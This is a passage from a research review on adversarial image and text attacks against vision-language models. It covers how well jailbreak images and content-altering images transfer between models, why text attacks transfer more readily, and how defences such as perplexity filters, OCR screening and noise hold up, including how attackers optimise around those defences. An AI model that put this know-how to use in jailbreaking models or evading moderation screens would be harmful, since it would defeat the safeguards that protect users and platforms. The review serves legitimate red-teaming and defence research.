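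Even the LLaVA result is doubtful. The 18.5% comes from questions asked without any image, so the rise to about 32% combines the effect of the adversarial pattern with the effect of adding an image. The second effect can be large for LLaVA-1.5. In the blank-image experiments described earlier, a plain white image cut one version's refusals of harmful requests by more than half. The paper doesn't report results for an ordinary photograph, which would have been the right comparison.

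The comparison with GCG is fairer here than in the previous section, because neither attack used the model under test. GCG's text attack scored about 19 to 38 points higher than the image attack on the first three models. The two were almost equal on LLaVA-1.5. However, that model contains a version of Vicuna, which was used in developing GCG, so GCG's 33.2% there may not be full transfer.

Papers from 2026 report more success. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports that earlier images transferred poorly, and attributes this to overfitting to a single attacked model. It reports strong transfer with a new method. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) tested three closed models from 2024 with images built on the open model Qwen-VL, using a perturbation budget of 32/255. On average, these images succeeded in 17.0% of cases on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude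 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. An older image attack reached 10.0%, 5.9% and 11.6% on the same models.

These averages combine very different results from four collections of harmful requests. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the new images succeeded 58.7% of the time with one collection and 11.4% with another. The results table also doesn't show how often the models answered the same requests without an attack, so they may have answered some of them anyway. The comparison with the older attack is better evidence because both attacks were tested on the same models and requests. The new images' success rate was 7 percentage points higher on GPT-4o and about 23 points higher on each of the other two models. The new images are a real improvement on the near-zero results of 2024, but they remain far less reliable than those an attacker can make for an open model.

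### Pictures that change what a model sees

Image attacks that change how a model describes a picture transfer much better, even to leading closed models. For example, people looking at an altered photograph still see a sleeping dog, but the model describes a street market. The attacker doesn't try to make the model follow an instruction or break a rule, so there is nothing for the model to refuse.

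Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested adversarial images on 24 models. They built the images using only openly available image encoders, without querying the target models. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the images succeeded 77.1% of the time on ten leading commercial models and 81.7% on 14 other widely used ones. The lowest success rate on any model was 49.2%.

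The target model described both the altered picture and the picture it was meant to resemble. Another model then rated how similar the two descriptions were, and the attack counted as a success if the rating was above 0.5 out of 1. This standard is fairly loose, because two descriptions can be similar without agreeing on every object, but unrelated pictures rarely meet it. Two older attacks in the same test had average success rates of only 0.6% and 2.1% across the ten leading models.

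One of the other attacks in that test came from Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, who had tried it on earlier versions of the same companies' models. Putting the two papers together shows how one attack fares as models change:

| Company | Li and colleagues' attack, earlier model | Same attack, later model | Nie and colleagues' attack, later model |
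|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 88.0% (GPT-5) | 43.5% (GPT-5.4) | 77.2% (GPT-5.4) |
| Anthropic | 8.2% (Claude 3.5) | 76.7% (Claude 4.6) | 81.6% (Claude 4.6) |
| Google | 78.9% (Gemini 2.0) | 77.6% (Gemini 3.1) | 80.9% (Gemini 3.1) |

The attack became half as successful on OpenAI's models and nine times as successful on Anthropic's. Different teams ran the tests and may have used different pictures, but that is unlikely to explain changes this large. Newer models are evidently not always harder to fool, and a low success rate on one version is weak evidence of a low rate on the next.

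Li and colleagues also measured an easier goal, making the model's description stop matching the original picture. Their attack succeeded 98.7% of the time on GPT-4o, 99.2% on GPT-5, 97.6% on Gemini 2.0 and 66.7% on Claude 3.5. The Claude figure probably overstates how well the attack works. The weakest attack in the comparison, which almost never produced a chosen scene on any model, scored 36.1% on Claude 3.5 by this measure and 5% to 8% on the others. Claude seems to have often described a picture and a barely changed copy differently enough to count as a success.

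Smaller changes to the picture work less often. On six leading models, Nie and colleagues report an average success rate of 81.4% with a budget of 16/255, 67.3% with 12/255 and 47.7% with 8/255. At the smallest budget, the rate ranged from 25% on Kimi K2.5 to 59% on Qwen3.5. The pictures also have some effect when the user asks something other than "describe this". The same six models answered 60.7% of questions about ordinary photographs correctly, but only 16.1% after the attack. This drop shows that the models often failed to recognize the original scene, but not that they recognized the one the attacker intended.

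More reasoning didn't protect the models. On GPT-5.5, the attack succeeded 64% of the time with reasoning off and 70% with high reasoning, a difference that could be chance. This makes sense if the error happens before the reasoning begins, because a model that has mistaken a dog for a market will base its reasoning on that mistake.

Changing what a model sees in a picture can be harmful even if the model doesn't obey any instruction from the attacker. Some websites use vision-language models to screen uploaded pictures, and an attacker can get an unsafe picture past the screen if the model overlooks what is in it. Nie and colleagues tested two models on pictures from a benchmark of unsafe images, before and after altering them. GPT-5.5 recognised 76.3% of the unaltered pictures as unsafe and 9.1% of the altered ones. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 65.7% and 1.0%.

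### Does transfer follow the vision encoder?

If an attack works by changing how a model encodes an image, the vision encoder should matter more than the language model. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) conclude that it does in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They built four versions of LLaVA with the same language model and different encoders, made images that degrade each version's captions, and tested every image on all four.

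The first encoder was CLIP. The second, FARE, is a version of CLIP that its makers retrained to resist adversarial images. The remaining two, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, are larger encoders from a separate project that also trained them to resist attacks. The table gives caption quality (CIDEr, where higher is better) with a budget of 8/255:

| Encoder used to make the pictures | Tested on CLIP | Tested on FARE | Tested on AdvXL-H | Tested on AdvXL-G |
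|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered pictures) | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
| FARE | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

Images that ruined the CLIP version's captions had no effect on either AdvXL version, even though all three used the same language model.

Malik and colleagues also say that attacks transfer well within a family of encoders, but their results only partly support this. Pictures made with FARE did serious damage to the CLIP version, while pictures made with CLIP barely affected the FARE version. Pictures made with AdvXL-H lowered the score of AdvXL-G, which is in the same family, by about 15 points, but lowered the score of FARE, which is in the other family, by about 21.

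Robustness may explain much of this. Three of the four encoders had been trained against adversarial images, so images made with the fourth may have failed on the others simply because those were harder to disturb. The experiment also varied only the encoder. Showing that the encoder matters more than the language model would require changing the language model while keeping the encoder fixed.

Two other papers found similar differences between encoders. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) tested four models that match pictures with captions. Success varied substantially between pairs of models, and attacks that transferred well from one model to another didn't necessarily transfer well in the other direction. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) compared which parts of a picture different encoders rely on. One encoder drew on several regions,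 while another concentrated on a few patches, and the patches that mattered to an encoder on its own weren't always the ones LLaVA used when it answered. An attacker who alters the patches that matter to one encoder may therefore miss the ones another model depends on.

These differences make the results on closed models more surprising, since nobody outside the companies knows which encoders those models use. Nie and colleagues found that CLIP's later layers represent pictures similarly to those of two open models, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL3.5. LLaVA's encoder is a CLIP model, so only the InternVL comparison is very informative. The attack's success is indirect evidence that the closed models' encoders also resemble CLIP in this respect.

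### Changed content and hidden instructions

So far, adversarial images that change what a model recognizes in them have transferred well to other models, but images that make a model behave in a certain way mostly haven't. In 2023, Bailey and colleagues pointed to this difference to explain why other teams' images worked on models they weren't developed on, while their own did not.

An attack plausibly transfers when developers have trained both models to respond to the altered representation in the same way. Suppose two models share an encoder but have different projectors and language models. If an attacker changes a photograph of a dog until the encoder represents it as a turtle, both models will probably call it a turtle, because their developers trained them to describe that representation correctly. Now suppose the altered photograph instead makes the first model talk like a pirate.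 The search found vectors that happen to have this effect on that model. The second model probably won't react the same way, because nobody trained it to.

Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment with one-stage and two-stage models comes close to a direct test. Both kinds of training leave the encoder unchanged, so both language models received the same encoder output, yet the jailbreak images still failed to transfer. A content change that depended only on the encoder should have transferred, although nobody tried one on this pair.

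Safety training can't fully explain why jailbreaks transfer less well than attacks that make a model describe a picture falsely. Only jailbreaks have to overcome a refusal, but Bailey and colleagues' pictures were designed just to make a model output a fixed sentence, which models have no general reason to refuse, and they still failed on BLIP-2 as completely as any jailbreak.

Transfer also depends on the quality of the search. The two weakest attacks in Nie and colleagues' comparison also tried to change what the model sees, but they failed almost every time on the models that the best attack fooled in 77% of cases. Aiming to change the content is therefore not enough for an attack to transfer. Most of the improvement from 2% to 77% came from several rounds of work on better methods. Schaeffer and colleagues used a fairly basic search, so jailbreak images may improve in the same way, and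 the figures from *Seeing No Evil* suggest that they have begun to.

The two kinds of attack also have different standards for success. A content-changing picture succeeds if one description roughly matches one scene. A jailbreak image has to work for many requests, and one meant to force a fixed sentence has to get every token right. The falling loss on BLIP-2 shows that an attack can partly transfer and still score zero. None of these papers used the same search for both goals on the same models, so it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from the goal rather than the method or the scoring.

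Content-changing images usually succeed more often than jailbreak images, but Claude 3.5 is an exception. Li and colleagues' content-changing images succeeded on it 8.2% of the time, while the jailbreak images in *Seeing No Evil* succeeded 29.6% of the time. On GPT-4o, the rates were 78.4% for content changes and 17.0% for jailbreaks. The 29.6% is uncertain because no rate without an attack was reported for comparison, but the 8.2% alone shows that a content change can fail on a model with no reported special defence.

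An image can also contain an instruction, such as one written on a sign. Shayegani and colleagues' pictures, described earlier, combined the two ideas. The search used only CLIP, but LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2 both responded to the pictures' content at least some of the time, whether it was a written pirate instruction or the missing subject of a vague question.

This suggests that it is better to divide the results by what the attack relies on than by whether the attacker wants a false description or a certain behaviour. An attack transfers more easily when it relies on something that many models have learned to recognise, such as a market, a turtle or a line of writing, and poorly when it relies on one model's accidental reaction to an unfamiliar pattern. The best jailbreak images of 2026 are hard to classify this way because their makers haven't shown whether the target models recognise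 something in them or share the same accidental reaction.

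## Why do text attacks carry over to other models more readily than image attacks?

Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to where an attack makes its change. A data-space attack changes the input that all models receive, such as the words of a message, while a representation-space attack changes the vectors inside one model. They hypothesize that data-space attacks can transfer across models, but that representation-space attacks transfer only if the models' representations are aligned. They count jailbreak images as representation-space attacks, which is the most disputable step in their argument because an image is also an input.

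### Two networks that compute the same function

Take a network that turns an input $x$ into a vector $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers and computes a score $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $w$ is a fixed list of weights. A second network transforms the vector with an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjusts the weights to compensate:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top}w$$

$$\tilde f(x) = (Q^{\top}w)\cdot(Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w\cdot(QQ^{-1}\phi(x)) = f(x)$$

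Both networks give every input the same score, but they represent the input in different coordinates, like two maps of the same town with north pointing in different directions.

If an attacker changes the input, both scores change equally, because the two networks agree on every input. If the attacker instead adds a vector $\delta$ to the internal representation, the first score changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by

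$$\tilde w\cdot\delta = (Q^{\top}w)\cdot\delta = w\cdot(Q\delta)$$

Suppose $w$ is (1, 0), $\phi(x)$ is (3, 2) and $Q$ is a quarter turn anticlockwise. The first network's score is 3. The second network has the internal vector (2, −3) and the weights (0, −1), so its score is also 3. Adding (1, 0) to both internal vectors raises the first score to 4 and leaves the second at 3.

An attacker who may add a vector of limited length does the most damage by pointing it along $w$. For this attack, the share of the effect that reaches the second network is the transfer ratio

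$$R = \frac{w\cdot(Qw)}{\|w\|^2}$$

If $Q$ is a random rotation, $Qw$ points in a random direction, and $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1, so $R^2$ averages $1/H$ and $R$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{H}$ in size. More precisely,

$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}, \qquad \Pr(|R|\ge t) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{H-1}{2}\,t^2\right)$$

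With $H$ = 4,096, the vector length of many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average size of $R$ is about 0.012. The chance that it reaches 0.1 is at most $2e^{-20.5}$, which is less than 3 in a billion. $R$ is negative half the time, and the attack then pushes the second network slightly the wrong way.

| Numbers per vector | Average size of $R$ | Chance that $R$ reaches 0.1 in size |
|---|---|---|
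| 1,024 | 0.025 | below 1.3% |
| 4,096 | 0.012 | below 3 in a billion |
| 16,384 | 0.006 | below 1 in $10^{35}$ |

The average falls slowly, halving each time the vectors become four times as long, while the bound on the chance of a large effect falls exponentially.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation. But something like $Q$ occurs in practice, because training doesn't determine which neuron computes what. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, reorders the network's internal numbers but leaves its output unchanged.

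### Attacks on inner layers

Gupta and colleagues first tested the hypothesis on image classifiers, using a single change meant to work on any picture. Changes to the pixels worked about as well on other classifiers as on the attacked one, or slightly less well. Changes to an inner layer were just as effective on the attacked classifier but failed on others with the same architecture, whichever layer the researchers chose. A later version of the work, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, reports that inner-layer changes also fail to transfer between classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These comparisons are the cleanest evidence for the hypothesis because the models and the goal stay the same and only the place of the change differs.

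The language model experiments used soft prompts, which are freely chosen vectors placed in front of the embeddings of the user's message. They covered eight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, attacked with 80 vectors each. Only models with equally long vectors were compared, since a vector of 4,096 numbers doesn't fit a model that uses vectors of 5,120. The soft prompts almost always failed on other models. However, success on the attacked model itself varied a lot between random starting points, which limits what can be concluded from these failures.

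The same method gave a very different result on 13 closely related models: a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 12 versions of it fine-tuned (trained further) on three datasets. Many soft prompts worked as well on the other models as on the one they were made for. When two of these models processed the same text, the cosine similarity between their internal vectors averaged above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 for independently developed models.

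They also used CKA, which measures how closely the similarities between inputs in one model match those in another. Rotating a model's vectors doesn't change it. CKA was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions, but as high as 0.99 for some unrelated models, so two models can organise their inputs in almost the same way and still use unrelated coordinates. In the example with $Q$, CKA would be exactly 1 for a rotation, although only about 1% of the attack's effect survives.

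But the fine-tuned versions share nearly all their weights, so they have much more in common than their coordinates. A stricter test would translate an attack from one model's coordinates into those of an unrelated model. In the two-network example, the translated attack is $Q^{-1}\delta$, which restores the full effect because $w\cdot(QQ^{-1}\delta) = w\cdot\delta$.

Researchers have done something similar with steering vectors, which they add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that one model's direction can't be used directly in another because the two spaces differ in size and coordinates, so it fits a linear map, with an offset, between the two models' internal states on neutral text. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses such a map to carry steering vectors from a small model to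 a large one. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), a vector that changes the language of the answers still worked after being mapped between the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits its map to the vectors two models use for their output tokens. Once mapped, steering vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters had similar effects on the 8-billion-parameter model in most cases.

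Much of the difference between these language models therefore seems to be a difference in coordinates. A steering vector for French represents something both models have learned, but a soft prompt found by gradient descent may exploit a quirk of one model. Translating the prompt into the other model's coordinates would not help if that model lacks the quirk.

### Past the projector

To find out where image attacks stop transferring, Gupta and colleagues compared vision-language models' vectors for 100 small photographs at three points: after the vision encoder, after the projector, and in the language model's last layer. No two models had similar vectors after the projector, but in the last layer, the vectors of models built on the same language model were very similar again.

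Gupta and colleagues then skipped the encoder and projector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks transferred to other models, unlike the jailbreak pictures in the previous section. They conclude that the projector changes the representation so much that image attacks can't transfer. That fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that attacks failed to transfer between the models with one training stage and those with two.

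The attacks transferred in the same space where the measurements found no two models alike. These results are consistent because the measurements compared the vectors that different projectors produce from the same photograph, while the attack depended on how different language models respond to the same vectors. If the target models were built on the same language model, this is close to the soft-prompt experiment with fine-tuned versions, and the transfer is unsurprising.

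The experiment shows that the language models weren't the obstacle to transfer, which leaves the encoder and the projector as the remaining candidates. It doesn't give an attacker a picture to upload, because there may be no picture that produces the optimised vectors, even in the model they were made for.

Malik and colleagues argue that the weakness lies in the encoder, whose features carry an adversarial picture's harmful signal before it reaches the language model. However, their transfer experiments used pictures that ruin captions. Differences between encoders can't fully explain why jailbreak pictures fail to transfer, because transfer also failed between models with the same frozen encoder.

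### Is a picture input data or a representation?

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* argues against classifying adversarial images as data-space attacks, even though they fit the plain definition because every model opens the same image file. If they were data-space attacks, they should transfer under the hypothesis. Text enters a model through a shared, discrete tokenizer, while an image passes through a continuous projector that differs from model to model. The same change to the pixels therefore produces perpendicular changes in two models' vectors, much as the same $\delta$ did in the two networks.

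Text and images differ less than this explanation suggests. Every language model has its own embedding table, so words also become model-specific vectors, and not all models share a tokenizer. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), the paper that introduced GCG, found that its adversarial texts worked even on models that use completely different tokens for the same text. Image classifiers also count against this explanation, because pixel attacks transfer between them even though each has its own continuous first layer.

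A more serious difficulty is that different coordinates after the projector are not enough to stop an image attack from transferring, as a variation on the two-network example shows. Suppose a second vision-language model has a projector that rotates every vector by $Q$, and a language model that undoes the rotation before doing anything else. The same picture produces nearly perpendicular vectors in the two models, but both give the same answer, and every adversarial picture transfers. To stop the transfer, the later part of the second model must also fail to compensate for the difference.

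Input attacks transfer in the example because the two networks are built to agree on every input. Real models agree on ordinary inputs because their developers trained them to, but an adversarial search looks for unusual inputs, where nothing guarantees agreement. The derivation explains well why internal changes fail to transfer, but it assumes that text attacks do transfer.

A more defensible version of the hypothesis is that separately trained projectors agree on ordinary photographs but disagree on strange patterns, much as the previous section suggested for whole models. It then matters less whether a picture counts as data or as a representation. This version also fits the fact that content-changing pictures transfer even though they pass through the same unaligned projectors. For example, in *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues found a single pixel pattern that deceives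 various CLIP encoders and the vision-language models built on them, whichever picture it is added to.

Gupta and colleagues list three ways other teams' transferable images differ from the ones they studied. Some change the meaning of the picture, and some make a model generally more toxic instead of making it comply with requests. Others aim at one particular output, while the images Gupta's team studied had to work for any harmful request. The team leaves open which of these differences matters most.

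They also didn't test any early-fusion models, though they suggest that Rando and colleagues' images failed to transfer for the same reason. Chameleon's results don't fit that explanation well. Its two sizes use the same image tokenizer, so images enter both as tokens from a shared codebook, much as text does. If a shared discrete tokenizer made attacks transfer, images made on the smaller Chameleon should have had some success on the larger one, but they had none. The evidence is weak, because the larger model also resisted nearly all the text attacks, and putting the real tokenizer back had already weakened the images.

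### Text attacks also depend on what models share

Shared input alone does not make an adversarial text work on every model. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested adversarial texts on 13 open models and found that they transferred inconsistently. The target's training made a large difference. Models trained on people's preferences between answers were extremely hard to jailbreak even when the search targeted them directly, while models trained only on example answers were highly susceptible. Some attacks therefore fail to transfer because the target is robust, and those failures are weak evidence about the models' representations.

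Pixel attacks on other kinds of models usually don't transfer either. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations*, start from the observation that adversarial examples often transfer poorly, which they attribute to differences in the models' decision boundaries and internal features.

To find out when text does transfer, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 33 jailbreak methods on 313 harmful requests against 20 open models. They took ten answers to each of the resulting 10,329 prompts, because a single answer is an unreliable measure of how well a jailbreak works. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents 10,000 harmless prompts. For every prompt, each model has a list of the 100 other prompts whose vectors lie closest. With $G$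 and $G'$ as the sets of all such links in the two models, the similarity is

$$m = \frac{|G\cap G'|}{|G\cup G'|}$$

If the two lists for every prompt had 50 entries in common, $m$ would be 50/150, or one third.

A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the first model and if the two models were similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

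Angell and colleagues then deliberately increased the similarity by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions, without showing it how the other model responded to harmful requests or jailbreaks. The two models' representations became more similar, and attacks made on the imitator transferred better to the model it had imitated. This is good evidence that similarity improves transfer, although imitation also changes the model's outputs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the representations. The GCG paper reported a similar pattern in 2023, when texts optimised on LLaMA models trained on Claude's outputs had the highest average success on a group of closed models.

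These results can fit the hypothesis even though the transfer of text, a shared input, still depends on representations. The similarity that Angell and colleagues measured, $m$, is based on lists of nearest neighbours. Rotating a model's vectors leaves these lists unchanged, so $m$ does not measure whether models share coordinates. Soft prompts seem to need models with the same coordinates, while text only needs models that organise their inputs in similar ways.

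Some text attacks also transfer more readily than others. A later version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell et al., 2026) reports that jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character transfer far more often than those written in a cipher. Angell and colleagues suggest that natural-language attacks use something the models have in common, while ciphers rely on one model's peculiarities. This closely resembles the contrast between pictures that change what a model recognises and pictures that depend on an accidental reaction.

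GCG strings look like nonsense, so it is less obvious what different models' responses to them could have in common. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) offers a partial answer. Of the string's own properties, the best predictor of transfer was how far it pushed the model's internal state away from the direction associated with refusing. Strings that push one model further seem more likely to push other models the same way.

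Images also cause such shifts. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) subtracts a model's internal state without the image from its state with the image, then measures how far the difference extends along the direction from the average refusal state to the average successful-jailbreak state. This supports the idea that an image works by changing the representation, but a nonsense string does that too, so the shift alone can't explain why the string transfers and the image doesn't.

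### Other reasons why image attacks might fail

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that image attacks may transfer poorly because there are vastly more possible pictures than short texts, so the search may easily find a picture that works only on the models it attacks. This would explain why attacking eight models together took no longer than attacking one, and why doing so didn't help with attacking a ninth.

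The freedom to set more values can't be the whole explanation, because classifier attacks and content-changing pictures can also use every pixel, and they transfer. The soft prompts that transferred between versions of Llama also consisted of more than 200,000 freely chosen numbers. But greater freedom could make the other problems worse, because a search with more choices is more likely to end on a pattern that two models respond to differently.

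Lin and colleagues found that the resulting pictures are fragile. On LLaVA-1.5, changing the model's weights by as little as 0.0002 made a successful jailbreak picture fail. They also mixed the picture's internal features with those of an ordinary photograph. The attack still worked with 40% ordinary features at layer 31 of the language model, but at layer 11 it needed more than 90% of its own features. As the search went on, the picture depended more on fine detail and less on the coarser structure that carries most of a picture's meaning.

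This explains why Schaeffer and colleagues' pictures gradually stopped working as a model's training continued. But Lin and colleagues' remedy, which makes the attack less dependent on early layers and fine detail, helped only moderately, raising success on three other adapter-based models by 0.5 to 11 percentage points over the standard attack. Either the remedy leaves some of the fragility in place, or something else also limits transfer.

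*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* gives stronger evidence that the search matters. Its method limits the search to smooth patterns that keep working when the picture is moved or rotated, and it rewards answers with roughly the right meaning instead of one exact wording. The researchers built the picture on one Qwen model and tested it on two separately trained models from the same family and on models from other families. On one collection of harmful requests, three of the target models, including both Qwen targets, mostly refused when given only the text part of the attack. On those three, removing the limits on the picture cut the attack's success by more than two thirds, and removing the looser reward cut it by about half.

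The attacked model and the targets from other families have different projectors, and nobody aligned them. If an adversarial image still transfers, unaligned projectors don't always prevent transfer, though they may make it harder.

With the limits, shapes resembling letters appeared in the pattern, which otherwise had no visible structure. Similar shapes had appeared in Bailey and colleagues' moving patches. The paper argues that many models respond to these shapes because their developers trained them to read text in pictures. If so, the attacks transfer because they look a little more like writing, but nobody has shown directly that the target models read anything in them.

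Text searches also overfit, but less severely. In the GCG paper, success on other models rose during the first half of a search and then began to fall, even though the loss on the attacked models was still decreasing slowly. Attackers can combine gradients from several models for both text and images, so this doesn't distinguish the two. The GCG paper explains that token gradients can be added up when models share a tokenizer, because they rank the same list of tokens, while embedding gradients can't, because each model has its own coordinates. Pixel gradients can also be added across models, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' attacks on eight models.

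### What if models' representations converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if they learn from different kinds of data. Gupta and colleagues warn that, if so, one representation-space attack might work on every model.

Recent work makes that less likely. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can get higher similarity scores merely because of their size. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Models still agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026)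 likewise concludes that models converge on relations between inputs, not on exact distances.

Even complete agreement on distances wouldn't make a raw representation-space attack transfer, because the random rotation in the two-network example also preserves every distance. Convergence would make attacks easier to translate between models, because a simple map would fit better. But fitting that map requires the internal states of both models, and an outsider doesn't have access to those of a closed model.

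Angell and colleagues found that agreement on neighbours between models predicts the transfer of text jailbreaks. If this agreement keeps growing, text attacks should transfer more readily, and so should pictures that rely on content many models recognise. Pictures that exploit one model's reaction to a strange pattern would transfer more readily only if models also came to agree on inputs that no developer trained them to handle.

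## Do defences built for text also protect the image input?

Some defences can protect both inputs because they act after text and pictures have entered the same network, either on the language model's internal states or on its answer. Defences that act earlier, such as a filter for typed text or a more robust vision encoder, protect only the input they handle. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) sorts defences by whether they retrain the model, adapt it while it runs or leave it unchanged, but where a defence acts matters more for whether it covers both text and images.

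### Perplexity filters

One common filter against text attacks measures perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text. For $m$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_m$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

The perplexity is 10 if the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, and 1,000 if it gives every token a probability of 1/1,000. GCG strings look like nonsense, so they tend to raise the perplexity. A version of the filter tested in *MPIDetector* (2026) uses the small model GPT-2 and rejects any text with a perplexity above 150.

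A perplexity filter can't score images in an adapter-based model, because the language model assigns no probabilities to continuous image vectors. Chameleon does predict image tokens, so Rando and colleagues could calculate the perplexity of its images. GCG texts made for single requests raised the average perplexity per token by 2.51 compared with the same requests alone. Adversarial images made with the soft-choice stand-in lowered it by 1.14 compared with requests accompanied by ordinary images, so a filter that looks for high perplexity would let them through. The tokens of an ordinary photograph are probably already hard to predict, so a strange pattern doesn't stand out.

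A filter could also reject unusually low perplexity, but we can't tell from an average change of −1.14 how much adversarial and ordinary images overlap in perplexity. An attacker who knew about the filter could include perplexity in the search. Even for text, the filter is less dependable than you would expect from the 2.51 increase, because the GCG text trained on ten requests raised perplexity by only 0.14 and still succeeded on half of the test requests.

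Jica and colleagues point out that deployed defences against prompt injection, including perplexity filters and classifiers that detect instructions, check the text input but not the pixels of an accompanying image.

### Filters that read the picture

A developer can extend a text filter to pictures by extracting the words with optical character recognition (OCR). *MPIDetector* tested a simple version that searches the extracted text for phrases on a list. This filter classified 92.38% of cases correctly and caught 88.31% of the attacks, but it tended to reject complex web pages whether or not they contained an attack.

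Web pages are difficult because ordinary ones are full of commands. The guardrail in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) therefore judges the text on a screenshot against what the user asked for. "Add to cart" is normal on a shop's page and counts as suspicious only if following it would lead the agent away from its task. One of the paper's methods restates any command found in the text as a short instruction and compares it with the user's own. *SnapGuard* (2026), a detector for agents that work from screenshots, reads the text with a conventional OCR program, which takes less computation than a second vision-language model.

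*Repeat-After-Me* (2026) measured how often injected instructions in images still made three models call a tool when the models also received an OCR transcript. GPT-5-mini produced the transcripts:

| Defence | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, plus a warning about text found only in the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
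| Full transcript, marked before and after as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Cleaning the transcript leaves the injection in place, because the model still receives the original image. That may be why the full transcript marked as untrusted worked better as a defence than the cleaned one on all three models. The attacks were optimised against the models without these defences, so an attacker who prepared for them might do better.

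OCR filters also miss attacks that contain no words to extract, such as a picture whose pixels carry an adversarial pattern or a photograph altered so that the model mistakes a dog for a market.

Some researchers have tried turning untrusted text into images to weaken injected commands. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same 191 documents as text and as page images. On every model, commands to append a marker or change the format of the answer worked less often in images. But Qwen3-VL-8B still obeyed 77.96% of commands to replace its answer when they appeared in images.

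The conversion can also reduce performance. The models kept between 93.31% and 101.61% of their performance on the original questions, but the Qwen model kept only 61.99% when an answer required combining two passages.

Liu and colleagues also examined the internals of the Qwen model. A typed command acts through its own token positions, but when the command is written on a page image, the vision encoder spreads it across the page's vectors. If other models work the same way, a defence that finds and blocks suspicious tokens would be harder to apply to images.

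### Noise, compression and rewording

A developer can add random noise to every picture or compress it before the model receives it. People barely notice moderate noise, but it may disrupt a finely adjusted adversarial pattern. This kind of defence is mostly unavailable for typed text, because changing random letters in a message would damage its meaning much more.

In 2023, Bailey and colleagues tested noise and JPEG compression on pictures that made LLaVA answer with a fixed sentence. Pictures made with a larger perturbation budget withstood more noise. Patches trained to work anywhere in the picture survived high levels of both. Bailey and colleagues suggest this is because the patches contain readable letters, which people can still make out through the noise. They called the tests preliminary and used only a small set of instructions.

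More importantly, they hadn't trained the pictures to survive noise or compression. An attacker who knows that a website adds noise $\eta$ can search for a change that works on average over many noisy copies:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[L\big(F(x+\delta+\eta,\ q),\ y^*\big)\big]$$

This is called expectation over transformation. JPEG compression includes rounding, which an attacker can get past with a continuous approximation, as with an image tokenizer. A defence can therefore look strong only because the attacker's search was poorly suited to it. Bailey and colleagues cite the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke as a warning. They point to certified defences, which guarantee that no change within a stated budget can alter the model's prediction. That guarantee does not cover a jailbreaker who changes the pixels without limit.

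Malik and colleagues tested noise much more thoroughly in 2026. When they attacked a LLaVA model that used an ordinary CLIP encoder, its scores fell almost to zero. Adding noise raised the scores to about the level of models with robust encoders and left performance on unaltered pictures largely intact. The improvement remained when the attacker averaged the loss over noisy copies. Noise may work by bringing the attacked picture's vectors closer to the original's. At the projector's output, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.53 without noise and 0.71 with strong noise.

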